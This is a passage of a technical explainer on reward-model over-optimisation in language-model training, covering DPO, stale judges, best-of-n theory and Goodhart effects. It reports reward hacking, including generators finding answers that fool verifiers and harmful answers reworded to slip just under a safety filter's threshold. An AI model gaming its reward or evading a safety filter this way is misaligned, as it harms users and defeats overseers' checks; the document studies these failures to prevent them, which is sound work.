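Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, reaches the same target without reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues start from the rearranged formula, *r* = β ln(*q*\*/*p*) + β ln *Z*. For two answers to the same prompt, *Z* is the same and drops out of the difference between their scores. The generator's own probabilities can therefore replace the scores in the usual preference formula, σ(*r*<sub>chosen</sub> − *r*<sub>rejected</sub>), and training minimises

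−ln σ( β ln[*q*(chosen)/*p*(chosen)] − β ln[*q*(rejected)/*p*(rejected)] )

Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and the step is larger when the generator currently ranks the pair in the wrong order. The pairs can come from people, with no judge involved, or from a judge. In an experiment on film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues had the generator write four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and used a sentiment classifier to rank them, which gave six pairs per opening.

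A common way to build preference pairs is to draw many answers and pair the one the judge scores highest with the one it scores lowest. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) found that drawing more answers did not steadily improve the trained model, and worsened one already tuned to follow instructions. One possible reason is that the top answer is more often overrated when *n* is large. Another is that a judge that always marks the higher-scoring answer as the winner gives a tiny difference as firm a label as a large one. The preference formula assumes that the lower-scoring answer in a close pair sometimes wins. If it never does, the loss keeps falling as the generator raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's.

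### One base distribution, reweighted

Each method in this section multiplies the base probability of an answer by a factor that depends on its score, then rescales.

| Method | Factor on an answer's base probability | What sets the strength |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with redraws | 1 if the answer passes, 0 if it doesn't | threshold |
| Best-of-n | about *u*<sup>*n*−1</sup>, where *u* is the answer's percentile | *n* |
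| Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, or DPO | e<sup>*r*/β</sup> | β |

Guided decoding with exact fragment scores samples from the same kind of distribution one token at a time. Korbak and colleagues conclude from this that choosing the target distribution and sampling from it are separate problems. If the judge scores confident falsehoods too highly, the target distribution contains too many of them, and a better training algorithm would only reproduce that error more accurately.

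The formulas describe ideal results. A real fine-tuned model has limited capacity and training time, and what it learns on some prompts affects its outputs on others.

### How fine-tuning makes a judge out of date

When a classifier is used only as a filter, its error rates stay the same until someone changes the generator or the prompts, because filtering doesn't affect what the generator writes. Fine-tuning the generator changes the text that the classifier then scores, so its error rates can change too.

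Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse this as distribution shift. A judge of limited capacity can't match human preferences everywhere, so training fits it to the answers in its data, which usually come from the generator before reinforcement learning. The best fit to those answers is generally not the best fit to the answers the generator writes later. Even unlimited data of the same kind doesn't remove the error.

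Their remedy retrains the judge partway through on the original labelled pairs, so it needs no new labels, and gives more weight to pairs that the current generator would be more likely to write. In their experiments, a large reward model, rather than human raters, labelled the pairs and compared the final summaries with reference summaries. With a one-billion-parameter generator, ordinary reinforcement learning won 62.9% of comparisons, and the version with two rounds of retraining won 73.6%. DPO won 43.7% after a shorter run, which was used because longer training made it worse.

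That gain is weaker evidence that the judge was stale than its size suggests. To keep the weights stable, Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001, so even a pair that had become a million times more likely counted at most 1.4% more. They also changed the KL penalty to measure distance from the latest version of the generator. In a separate single run, that change alone, with the original judge, raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. The full method reached 71.7%, so about two-thirds of the improvement came without correcting the judge.

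*CharacterFlywheel* shows how quickly a judge's accuracy can drop on new data. A judge trained on preferences collected up to September 2024 agreed with human choices on 72.5% of pairs from its newest batch. On the next three batches, through December, it agreed on 56–58%, where guessing gives 50%. A judge retrained with the December data scored 74.2% on that batch. The generator changed over those months, but the prompts and the raters' tastes may have changed too, and the figures don't separate these causes.

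Training pairs go out of date in the same way. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the main weakness of standard DPO as training on pairs written by another model, often an older version, while the generator's own writing moves away from them. Online DPO draws new answers from the current generator at every step, has a judge score them, and trains on the best and worst. The textbook lists "no distribution shift" among its advantages. This is true of the answers, but a fixed judge still scores text that is less and less like its training data.

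There is decent evidence that training on fresh material helps. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) compared DPO on fixed pairs with a version that repeatedly draws new answers and labels them with a judge. Both started from the same data, and the repeated version did better. *CharacterFlywheel* trained the same model on either recent or older prompts and compared the results in a randomised trial on live users. Recent prompts raised its measure of how much active users engaged by 10.6%. This trial doesn't rely on the judge, but it measures engagement rather than truth.

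Retraining the judge as the generator changes can help, but it creates problems of its own. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that a fixed judge is likely to misjudge new kinds of answer, while a judge trained alongside the generator learns from data that its own scores have shaped. If the generator stops producing varied answers, feedback can no longer correct the judge's errors. In the experiments of *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026), simple updating during training drove the judge's accuracy towards chance and left the generator worse off than with a frozen judge. Updating helped only after the researchers balanced the data. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) likewise reports that earlier methods that alternate between updating the two models collapse after some number of batches, and that a small change to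 the generator's update rule prevents this. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) feeds the generator's current internal states to the judge so that the judge can adapt without full retraining.

A fixed judge doesn't always become less accurate as the generator trains. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a judge designed to give accurate probabilities scored 25,600 answers over each training run of a small Qwen generator, and the researchers compared its scores with an answer key the judge had no access to. Its probabilities differed from the actual share of correct answers by 7.4 percentage points on average, against 14.1 for a conventional judge built on the same model. Its average score never exceeded the generator's true accuracy, and the gap between them stayed flat. The study checked directly for the expected loss of accuracy and found none, but it tested only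 one small generator on questions with known answers.

### Training a generator to pass a filter

Many deployed systems use a filter and fine-tuning together. A safety classifier screens the output, and developers train the generator so that the classifier blocks less of it. Ball and Haupt (2026) argue in *Don't Walk the Line* that this can make the whole system worse.

Suppose a filter blocks any answer it rates at least 0.5 likely to be unsafe, and a model is trained with a reward for passing the filter. If a harmful answer scores 0.55, rewording it until it scores 0.45 earns the full reward, and making it any safer earns nothing more. Training can therefore leave answers just below the threshold, where the classifier is least reliable, and some of these will be harmful answers that get through. Small changes in wording will also push harmless answers above the threshold, and the filter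 will block them.

Ball and Haupt prove that, under mild assumptions, the value of the system's decision is lowest when *t* is at the threshold. They assume that showing an answer becomes no more valuable as *t* rises, that blocking it becomes no less valuable, and that the developer sets the threshold where the two are equally valuable. The system shows answers below the threshold, so the value never rises as *t* approaches it, and blocks answers above the threshold, so the value never falls as *t* increases further.

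They therefore reward distance from it. Their method, Boundary Guidance, uses

reward = *u* + |*t* − 0.5|

where *u* is the score of an ordinary reward model for usefulness. A clearly harmful answer earns as much from the second term as a clearly safe one, since the filter will catch it. Answers scoring 0.55 and 0.45 each earn 0.05, and one scoring 0.9 earns 0.4.

The theorem supports avoiding the threshold, but it does not show that training to pass a filter drives answers there. Ball and Haupt did not test that claim, since none of their runs used a plain reward for passing. The formula for the KL-penalised optimum also gives some reason to doubt it. A pass-or-fail reward multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same factor, so at the optimum, passing answers would be no more concentrated near the threshold than the base generator's already are. Any extra crowding would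 have to come from how real training approaches the optimum, for instance by finding the smallest rewording that changes the verdict. That is plausible, but nobody has measured it in this setting.

The experiments instead compare generators trained with Boundary Guidance to the same generators before this training. Ball and Haupt used 7,880 prompts: 4,000 jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safety training), 3,000 ordinary instructions and 880 harmful questions. The filter was Llama Guard 2, an eight-billion-parameter safety classifier from Meta. GPT-4.1 rated the output of the whole system from 1 to 4 for helpfulness and from 0 to 3 for harmfulness. A blocked answer received the lowest helpfulness score and counted as harmless. Ball and Haupt also trained versions on the distance term alone, without *u*, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate those. The table gives the change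 from the generator before this training, with helpfulness listed first and harmfulness second.

| Generator | Full reward, rated by GPT-4.1 | Distance only, rated by GPT-4.1 | Distance only, rated by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | +0.13 / −0.09 | −0.73 / −0.25 | −0.84 / −0.55 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | +0.03 / −0.15 | +0.03 / −0.17 | −0.24 / −0.39 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | +0.03 / −0.03 | +0.04 / −0.05 | −0.20 / −0.24 |
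| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | −0.05 / −0.11 | +0.04 / −0.09 | +0.15 / −0.04 |

Harmfulness fell in every case, whichever model did the rating. The helpfulness results are much less certain. Without the usefulness score, the smallest generator learned to refuse nearly everything, which kept its responses far from the threshold. GPT-4.1 rated the other three about as helpful as before or slightly more so, but Gemini rated only the largest as improved and the two middle ones as clearly less helpful. Gemini didn't rate the models trained on the full reward, so we don't know whether a different rater would also show their small gains. Each result comes from a single training run.

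The results look weaker still when compared with training on *u* alone, with no term for the filter. Adding the distance term made Gemma less harmful, with a score of 0.04 instead of 0.11. It made no significant difference to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, made the 14-billion one less helpful, and made the smallest generator both less helpful and slightly more harmful. Much of the improvement in the table's first column may therefore come from the usefulness score. There was also little room to improve, because at least 87% of the answers from the three larger generators scored below 0.1 or above 0.9 before training.

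The quality of the classifier mattered a great deal. With a filter of two billion parameters instead of eight, distance-only training cut the 7-billion-parameter Qwen's helpfulness from 2.99 to 2.10. Another variant rewarded the generator for making its answers more clearly harmful when a classifier had marked the prompt as unsafe, in the hope that the filter would catch them all. The filter missed some, and harmfulness rose for three of the four generators. Ball and Haupt acknowledge the same danger in their main method, where a harmful answer that the filter gives a 2% chance of being unsafe earns 0.48 from the distance term, almost the maximum.

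## What theory says about selecting on an imperfect score

How much of a high score comes from quality and how much from error depends on how the judge's errors are distributed.

### The winner's curse

Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an error, and the two are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Quality and error then contribute equally to the variation in scores, so the expected quality of an answer that scores *s* is *s*/2. The option that looks best is therefore usually not as good as it looks, which statisticians call the winner's curse.

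The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.5. The score's standard deviation is √2, so best-of-100 returns an answer that on average scores about 3.5 and has a true quality of about 1.8. The score overstates the gain by a factor of two, but average true quality keeps rising with the number of draws, *n*. Each further draw adds less, because the maximum grows only as the square root of ln *n*. Going from 100 draws to 10,000 raises quality from 1.8 to 2.7.

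When the judge is noisier, the winning draw tends to have a higher score but lower quality. If the error's standard deviation is 2 instead of 1, the winner of 100 draws has a score of about 5.6 and a quality of about 1.1.

### One mistake in a thousand

Now suppose that one answer in 1,000 has a flaw that makes the judge score it above every ordinary answer, although its true quality is −2. Best-of-*n* returns a flawed answer whenever it draws at least one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>. This is about 1% at *n* = 10, 63% at *n* = 1,000 and 98% at *n* = 4,000.

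| *n* | Winner's score, no flaw | Winner's quality, no flaw | Chance that a flawed answer wins | Average quality with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 10% | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 63% | −0.4 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | almost 100% | −2.0 |

The flaw would barely change the result of an ordinary accuracy test. Without the flaw, this judge ranks 75% of random pairs correctly. Only 0.2% of pairs contain a flawed answer, so the flaw can lower that figure by at most 0.2 percentage points. An error affects accuracy in proportion to how often the generator writes such answers. But best-of-*n* with a large *n* returns only answers from the very top of the score range, so the errors that matter are the ones large enough to put an answer there. A judge that is accurate on average can still make these errors, which form the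 upper tail of the error distribution.

### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding *t* falls more slowly, as *t* grows, than any exponential e<sup>−*at*</sup>. The normal distribution is not heavy-tailed. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (*Catastrophic Goodhart*, 2024) proved that when a judge's scores are heavy-tailed, a generator can reach any average score while staying arbitrarily close to the base distribution in KL divergence.

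Their proof moves a little probability far into the tail. Suppose the chance that an answer scores above *t* is 1/*t*³, so that one answer in a billion scores above 1,000, and those answers average 1,500. A generator changed only to write them 1% of the time gains about 15 points on average, at a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. If it instead writes answers that score above a million, and does so 0.001% of the time, it also gains about 15 points, but the divergence is 0.0003 nats. With a light tail, moving the threshold further out doesn't reduce the divergence in this way. If the chance of exceeding *t* is e<sup>−*t*</sup>, gaining 10 points by this method requires about 10 nats however far out the threshold lies.

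Kwa and colleagues also proved that a light-tailed quantity can hardly change when the KL divergence is close to zero. If true quality is light-tailed and the judge's errors are not, the score can therefore rise without limit while quality stays the same. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. Under slightly stronger assumptions, raising a filter's threshold indefinitely fails in the same way, and the answers that pass end up no better on average than the base generator's.

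If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit, as in the first example above.

The negative theorem shows that bad generators with a tiny KL divergence exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think the score and the divergence would more likely grow together. The theorem also can't apply to a judge whose scores must fall between 0 and 1. This is a reason to prefer bounded scores, but they don't remove the one-in-a-thousand flaw, because a flawed output only has to score slightly higher than the others.

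The trick works because KL divergence averages the logarithm of the change in probability. In the first version, the generator writes the rare answers ten million times more often than before. Best-of-*n* can't do this because it multiplies any answer's probability by at most *n*. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that for a broad class of heavy tails, the average score under best-of-*n* grows no faster than a power of ln *n*. They proved a similar limit for training with a penalty on Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to large increases in probability. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is 11.5 nats for the first version of the trick and 18.4 nats for the second, so going further into the tail increases the penalty.

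Zhang and colleagues raised a judge's scores to powers of up to 10 to make their tail heavy, then trained a small generator on them. With a KL penalty, the generator's ratings from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed, whereas with a Rényi penalty they typically rose and levelled off. These results illustrate the theory well, but they aren't evidence that heavy tails occur in practice, and the paper doesn't claim that heavy tails do.

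Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They had one, Starling 7B, score 16,000 answers written by a Llama chat model, and the scores were approximately normal. They also searched for strings of tokens that Starling overrates. A model that produced the best of these strings 1% of the time would raise its average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of more than 13 nats from the original model. This is decent evidence against catastrophic Goodhart for Starling, although the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10<sup>2000</sup> possible strings.

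### Light tails are not enough

Researchers do find over-optimisation with judges of this kind, which the positive theorem would rule out. Kwa and colleagues attribute this to real errors depending on quality. In their example, quality is normal with variance 1. The judge scores very good and very bad answers exactly, but for answers with quality between −1 and 1 it adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Yet among answers scoring above 4, misjudged middling ones outnumber excellent ones by more than 500 to one. Kwa and colleagues state that the average quality of the selected answers tends to 0 as the threshold rises. The limit is actually 1, because the better middling answers need a smaller error to pass, but even the strictest selection still ends up with middling answers.

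*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) relates the outcome of optimisation to how heavy the error's tail is compared with quality's. If quality has the heavier tail, optimisation stays useful. As the error's tail gets relatively heavier, optimisation becomes useless and then harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) shows that the relative weight of the tails doesn't fully determine the outcome when errors depend on quality. In one of its examples, the error is heavy-tailed and quality falls towards zero under selection, yet quality falls faster when the error's tail is lighter.

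For questions with a right answer, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-*n* as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. Suppose both kinds of answer have normally distributed scores, with means μ<sub>c</sub> and μ<sub>w</sub> and standard deviations σ<sub>c</sub> and σ<sub>w</sub>. Going from one draw to two helps if correct answers score higher on average. With many draws, the larger standard deviation decides the contest, because the highest of *n* scores lies roughly √(2 ln *n*) standard deviations above the mean. If correct answers have the higher mean and incorrect ones the wider spread, accuracy rises and then falls towards zero. The highest incorrect score catches up at about

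*n*\* = exp[ (μ<sub>c</sub> − μ<sub>w</sub>)² / 2(σ<sub>w</sub> − σ<sub>c</sub>)² ]

*n*\* roughly estimates where the trouble starts, not the exact best *n*, and it is extremely sensitive to the difference in standard deviations. If the means differ by 1, *n*\* is about 260 when the standard deviations differ by 0.3 and about 3,000 when they differ by 0.25.

This reversal can happen even when scores follow a light-tailed distribution such as the normal. Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a generator and a maths or coding problem. Correct answers generally had a higher average score, but incorrect answers often had a larger variance in score, a combination that produces the reversal.

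Accuracy can also fall and then recover, only rise, or only fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) finds the same four shapes for true quality under best-of-*n* and related methods. A curve that rises and then falls has only one peak, so a developer can search efficiently for the best *n*, but the search requires a measure of true quality.

### What a small average error can hide

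In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) asked how good the selected answer can be if we know only the judge's average error. For a single prompt, they define ε² as the average squared difference between the judge's score and true quality, over answers drawn from the base distribution. This is roughly what developers reduce when they train a judge on a generator's own answers.

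They combine this error with coverage, a measure of how readily the base generator already writes the answers we want. Let *p* be the base distribution and *q*\* the distribution of a better generator that we would like to match. Then

*C* = average of *q*\*(answer)/*p*(answer) under *q*\*

A high *C* means poor coverage. If the better generator produces only the best 1% of the base generator's answers, in their original proportions, each of those answers is 100 times as likely as it was under the base generator, and *C* = 100.

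Huang and colleagues proved that for any method of selection, and any attainable *C* of at least 16, some combination of judge and true quality makes the method fall short of the better generator by at least

¼ √(*C*ε²)

With *C* = 100 and ε = 0.1, the shortfall is at least 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average error looks small because it includes answers that nobody wants to select. A judge that is exactly right on 99% of answers and wrong by a full point on the other 1% has ε = 0.1. If the better generator writes only answers from that 1%, the judge's scores do not help find them.

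A low error on the judge's own kind of data therefore guarantees a good result after optimisation only when that error is small compared with 1/√*C*. More ambitious targets need a more accurate judge.

### The critical number of draws

For best-of-*n*, Huang and colleagues proved an upper limit on the shortfall. Leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, and with quality on a scale from 0 to 1, it is

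*C*/*n* + ε√*n*

The first term is the risk that no draw is as good as the better generator's answers, and more draws reduce it. The second is the loss caused by the judge's errors. Best-of-*n* makes any answer at most *n* times as likely as before, so it can raise the judge's average squared error from ε² to at most *n*ε², and its typical error from ε to at most ε√*n*.

The sum is smallest when *n* is proportional to (*C*/ε)<sup>2/3</sup>. With *C* = 10 and ε = 0.01, the best *n* is about 160 and the limit is about 0.19. If a better judge cuts the error to 0.001, the best *n* rises to about 740 and the limit falls to 0.04. The theorem leaves the constants unspecified, so these numbers only illustrate the scaling. A tenfold drop in error reduces this limit by a factor of about 4.6, whereas the general lower bound drops tenfold.

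Huang and colleagues showed that the shortfall does grow as ε√*n* in some cases, and that for every *n* there are cases in which best-of-*n* falls short by about ε<sup>2/3</sup>. A large *n* is necessary to find rare good answers, but it also increases the chance of selecting a bad answer because of a rare scoring error.

Best-of-*n* with the right *n* matches the general lower bound up to a logarithmic factor when the better generator raises no answer's probability by more than a modest factor. Questions with right and wrong answers meet this condition because the ideal generator writes only correct answers and can make them all more likely by the same factor.

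### Pessimism

In the theory of learning from fixed data, pessimism means assuming that an estimate may be wrong in the harmful direction, above all where there is little data. Huang and colleagues' algorithm applies this to answers that the base generator rarely writes. It aims for the distribution

new probability = base probability × max(0, (*r* − λ)/β)

where *r* is the judge's score, β sets the degree of caution and λ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the best distribution under a penalty on chi-squared divergence, which is half of *C* − 1 when *C* is calculated for the new distribution. The penalty thus limits the quantity that lets a small average error become a large one.

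KL-penalised training multiplies each answer's probability by e<sup>*r*/β</sup> instead, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose three answers have base probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and scores of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, and β is 0.1. The exponential rule gives them probabilities of 0.5%, 13% and 87%. The pessimistic rule sets λ to 0.425 and gives them 0%, 52.5% and 47.5%. The comparison is loose because β weights a different penalty in each rule, but the rules diverge further as β shrinks. With scores between 0 and 1, the exponential rule can multiply the ratio of two answers' probabilities by up to e<sup>1/β</sup>, while the pessimistic rule multiplies an answer's probability by at most about 1/β.

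To sample from this distribution, the algorithm draws *n* answers and uses their scores to estimate λ. It then accepts each answer in turn with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. Since β controls the caution, *n* only needs to be large enough to approximate the distribution well. With the right β, the shortfall is at most a constant times √(*C*ε²), the best possible rate. For a fixed β, the guarantee holds however large *n* becomes. Huang and colleagues add that a KL penalty can fail to achieve this rate however strong it is, so whether regularisation helps depends on both the choice of divergence and the strength of the penalty.

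They tested both methods on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with known answers. With OASST, the smallest of their four judges, accuracy under best-of-*n* rose and then fell as *n* grew, while the judge's score kept rising. Under the pessimistic algorithm, accuracy and the judge's score both levelled off. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single answer, with OASST and with ARMO-RM, the largest judge. Best-of-*n* used 8,192 draws.

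| Generator | OASST, best-of-*n* | OASST, pessimistic | ARMO-RM, best-of-*n* | ARMO-RM, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6 | +0.9 | +13.1 | +12.4 |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1 | +0.3 | +5.9 | +4.8 |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1 | +4.2 | +63.7 | +53.2 |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4 | +5.2 | +30.5 | +29.7 |

Pessimism prevented a loss with the weak judge but gained little. With the strong judge, best-of-*n* did at least as well as pessimism for every generator and clearly better for Mistral-7B. The comparison also gives pessimism an advantage, because Huang and colleagues report it at its best β but leave *n* untuned. They acknowledge that the two methods perform similarly once *n* is tuned. In practice, pessimism protects someone who doesn't know the right *n*, although they must choose β instead.

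### Changing the objective

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that the case against best-of-*n* depends on what one measures. When questions don't have right and wrong answers, people usually compare texts instead of scoring them. Sriraman and Block therefore measure a method by its win rate, the chance that its answer is truly better than a fresh draw from the base generator, with a tie counting as half. They measure the judge's error, ε<sub>pw</sub>, as the share of random pairs on which it disagrees with the true ranking. Doubling all the judge's scores changes the squared error but affects neither ε<sub>pw</sub> nor the answer that best-of-*n* picks.

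They proved that best-of-*n* with a well-chosen *n* is optimal for this objective up to a logarithmic factor. Its shortfall again has two parts. The judge's errors contribute at most about *n*ε<sub>pw</sub>, and the rest comes from the share of the better generator's output that is too rare for *n* draws to find. The examples behind the earlier lower bound rely on a small set of exceptionally good answers. These matter a great deal for average quality but hardly affect the win rate, because a win counts the same however good the answer is.

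Too many draws still do harm. If a judge ranks answers perfectly except that it gives the top score to the worst one in 1,000, the win rate peaks at about 94% when *n* is around 30. At *n* = 1,000 it falls to 37%, below the 50% for a single draw.

Sriraman and Block's remedy is much simpler than the pessimistic algorithm. It draws *n* answers, keeps the top *n*/*M* by score, and returns one of them at random. As *n* grows, this approaches a filter that passes the top 1/*M* of answers, so no answer becomes more than about *M* times as likely as before, however large *n* is. In the example, setting *M* to 25 keeps the top 4% of answers, of which one in 40 is flawed. The win rate is then about 96% for any large *n*. The method still needs a good choice of *M*, and Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-*n* to remain more popular wherever people can tune *n*.

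They also prove that Huang and colleagues' algorithm can be far from optimal for win rate. The two papers are compatible, since a low ε<sub>pw</sub> doesn't guarantee high average quality either. Which objective to use depends on how much harm a bad answer does. In casual conversation, a poor reply may matter no more than one lost comparison. A false statement about a drug dose can do more harm than many slightly better replies can make up for, and win rate doesn't measure the difference. If every answer is either true or false and all errors are equally bad, the two objectives coincide, and both papers find best-of-*n* close to optimal with the right *n*.

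### From worst cases to real judges

A lower bound of this kind shows that some judge with a given average error misleads the selection badly, not that typical judges do. Huang and colleagues plotted the scores of many answers to one GSM8K problem, and with ARMO-RM every incorrect answer scored below the highest-scoring correct one, so more draws could only help on that problem. They note that their algorithm may be too cautious for such a judge. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes a form of pessimism for best-of-*n* designed to exploit the possibility that real reward models' errors are less harmful than the worst case allows.

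The upper limits are more reassuring in principle because they hold for every judge with the stated error, but developers rarely know the values needed to calculate them. Both ε and *C* apply to a single prompt, and a judge that is accurate across thousands of prompts may be poor on one. Calculating *C* also requires knowing which answers the better generator would write.

Ordinary test sets can't show whether selection will be reliable, because they contain too few of the answers it would favour. Suppose people check 1,000 random answers to a prompt and find none that the judge badly overrates. At 95% confidence, this rules out only flaws that affect more than about 0.3% of answers. If answers with a flaw that common always got the top score, one would be selected 3% of the time in best-of-10 and 95% of the time in best-of-1,000. The test is therefore good evidence only when *n* is far smaller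 than the number of answers checked.

Checking selected answers finds flaws with much less work than checking random ones. If one answer in 1,000 is flawed and the score ranks flawed answers highest, a random sample of 20 will probably contain none, but about 13 of 20 answers each selected as the best of 1,000 will be flawed.

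## Experiments where the right answer is known

School maths problems come with answer keys, so a program can check thousands of the answers that a judge ranks highest, where its errors do the most damage. When a task has no key, researchers can choose a large reward model as the "gold" judge and define true quality as its score. They then train smaller judges on the gold judge's scores, as ordinary judges are trained on human judgements. In both designs, the optimisation uses only the learned judge, and the researchers compare its scores with the key or the gold judge afterwards. These are the cleanest tests of over-optimisation because the check is exact by definition and easy to repeat.

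### A verifier that helped up to 400 candidates

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K and one of the first judges of this kind. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 generator on about 7,500 training problems, sampled 100 solutions to each, and labelled a solution correct if its final answer matched the answer key. They then trained a separate model, the verifier, to predict these labels. For each test problem, the system sampled 100 solutions and returned the one the verifier scored highest (best-of-100). With six-billion-parameter models, this method did slightly better than a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter generator that answered each problem once.

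Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the number of candidates up to 400 and then started to fall. Best-of-400 has a KL divergence of about 5 nats from the generator. They suggest that searching further turns up "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". A small verifier with a large generator also worked much better than the reverse, which they took as a hint that the verifier relies on fairly coarse cues.

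Choosing the final answer by a vote among several top-ranked solutions improved the results further. With 100 candidates, it worked best to include the top three to five solutions, and with 3,200, about the top 30. Voting probably helps because a wrong solution that the verifier ranks highly gets only one vote, and the other top solutions may have different answers.

### A large judge in place of people

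With an answer key, researchers can only mark answers right or wrong. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, wanted to measure how quality rises and falls on general instructions, which would have taken an enormous number of human ratings. They instead used a gold judge, a reward model with six billion parameters that OpenAI had trained on human preferences. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained judges with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the other 10,000 for testing. They then optimised a generator against each judge, using best-of-*n* or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold scores of its answers.

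The gold score rose and then fell under both methods. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, and setting the unoptimised generator's score to zero, two formulas fit the curves well:

best-of-*n*: gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: gold score = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

Here α determines the early gain and β determines how much over-optimisation reduces it. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. The reinforcement learning curve falls more gradually, returning to zero at *e* times the distance of its peak, or about 7.4 times the divergence.

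Fitting a formula to existing data is easy, so predicting new data is a better test. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using results up to *n* = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to *n* = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula still fit.

The basic winner's curse can't explain why the gold score falls, because normally distributed errors that are independent of quality only slow its gains. Gao and colleagues attribute the slower growth to such noise, and the fall mainly to answers unlike those the judge was trained on.

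As the judge got larger, both coefficients changed smoothly and β fell, so quality peaked higher and later. More data also helped, though less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 training comparisons, judges of every size were hardly better than chance. Using four times as much new data helped substantially, but training four times on the same data made no difference.

Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes of generator, 1.2 billion and six billion parameters. The larger one gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

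Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* for the same gain, so KL divergence isn't a fair basis for comparing them. Their curves looked much more alike when plotted against the judge's own score, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

The result for the KL penalty is more troubling, because developers rely on the penalty to limit reward hacking. At any given divergence, the penalty raised the generator's score from the judge but not its gold score. The penalty had the same effect on true quality as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend heavily on the training settings.

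### How far more data goes

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the peak depends on the amount of preference data, a question Gao and colleagues had not cleanly answered. Their gold judge has 70 billion parameters, and the judges that learn from it have 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. They trained these smaller judges on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and measured best-of-*n* on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers each.

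They first proved a limit in a simplified model where the true qualities of answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With *M* comparisons, of which a share *p* is relevant to a given prompt, and a KL divergence of at most *K*, no method can gain more than

σ √(2 × min[*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)])

The data provide no basis for ranking answers that appear in no comparison, so choosing well is possible only among the roughly 2*pM* relevant answers that do appear. The best of that many normal draws grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number. If every comparison is relevant, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises this limit by only about 38%.

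The peak gold score did grow roughly as √(ln *M*). For the smallest judge, this form explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for growth as √*M* and 57.1% for growth in proportion to *M*. Growth as ln *M* fit almost as well, at 99.0%, and only the larger judges' results distinguished the two. Under either form, returns from increasing *M* diminish quickly. The result also held, with a slightly looser fit, when random noise reversed a third of the labels. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the allowed divergence grow with the logarithm of the amount of relevant data, because a lower limit wastes data and a higher one risks over-optimisation.

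### What a gold judge can't show

A gold judge defines quality, so it can't be wrong within the experiment. If it gives confident answers higher scores whether or not they are true, the smaller judges learn to do the same, the generator becomes more confident, and the gold score rises. The experiment detects only errors that the smaller judges add.

Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. Real over-optimisation also comes from the difference between the labels and what people actually want. As an example, they cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball when it wasn't. They also warn that reward models may be too similar to one another for the results to carry over to human raters. Their gold judge and smaller judges all came from the GPT-3 family. The measured fall in quality therefore probably understates the problem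 rather than exaggerating it.

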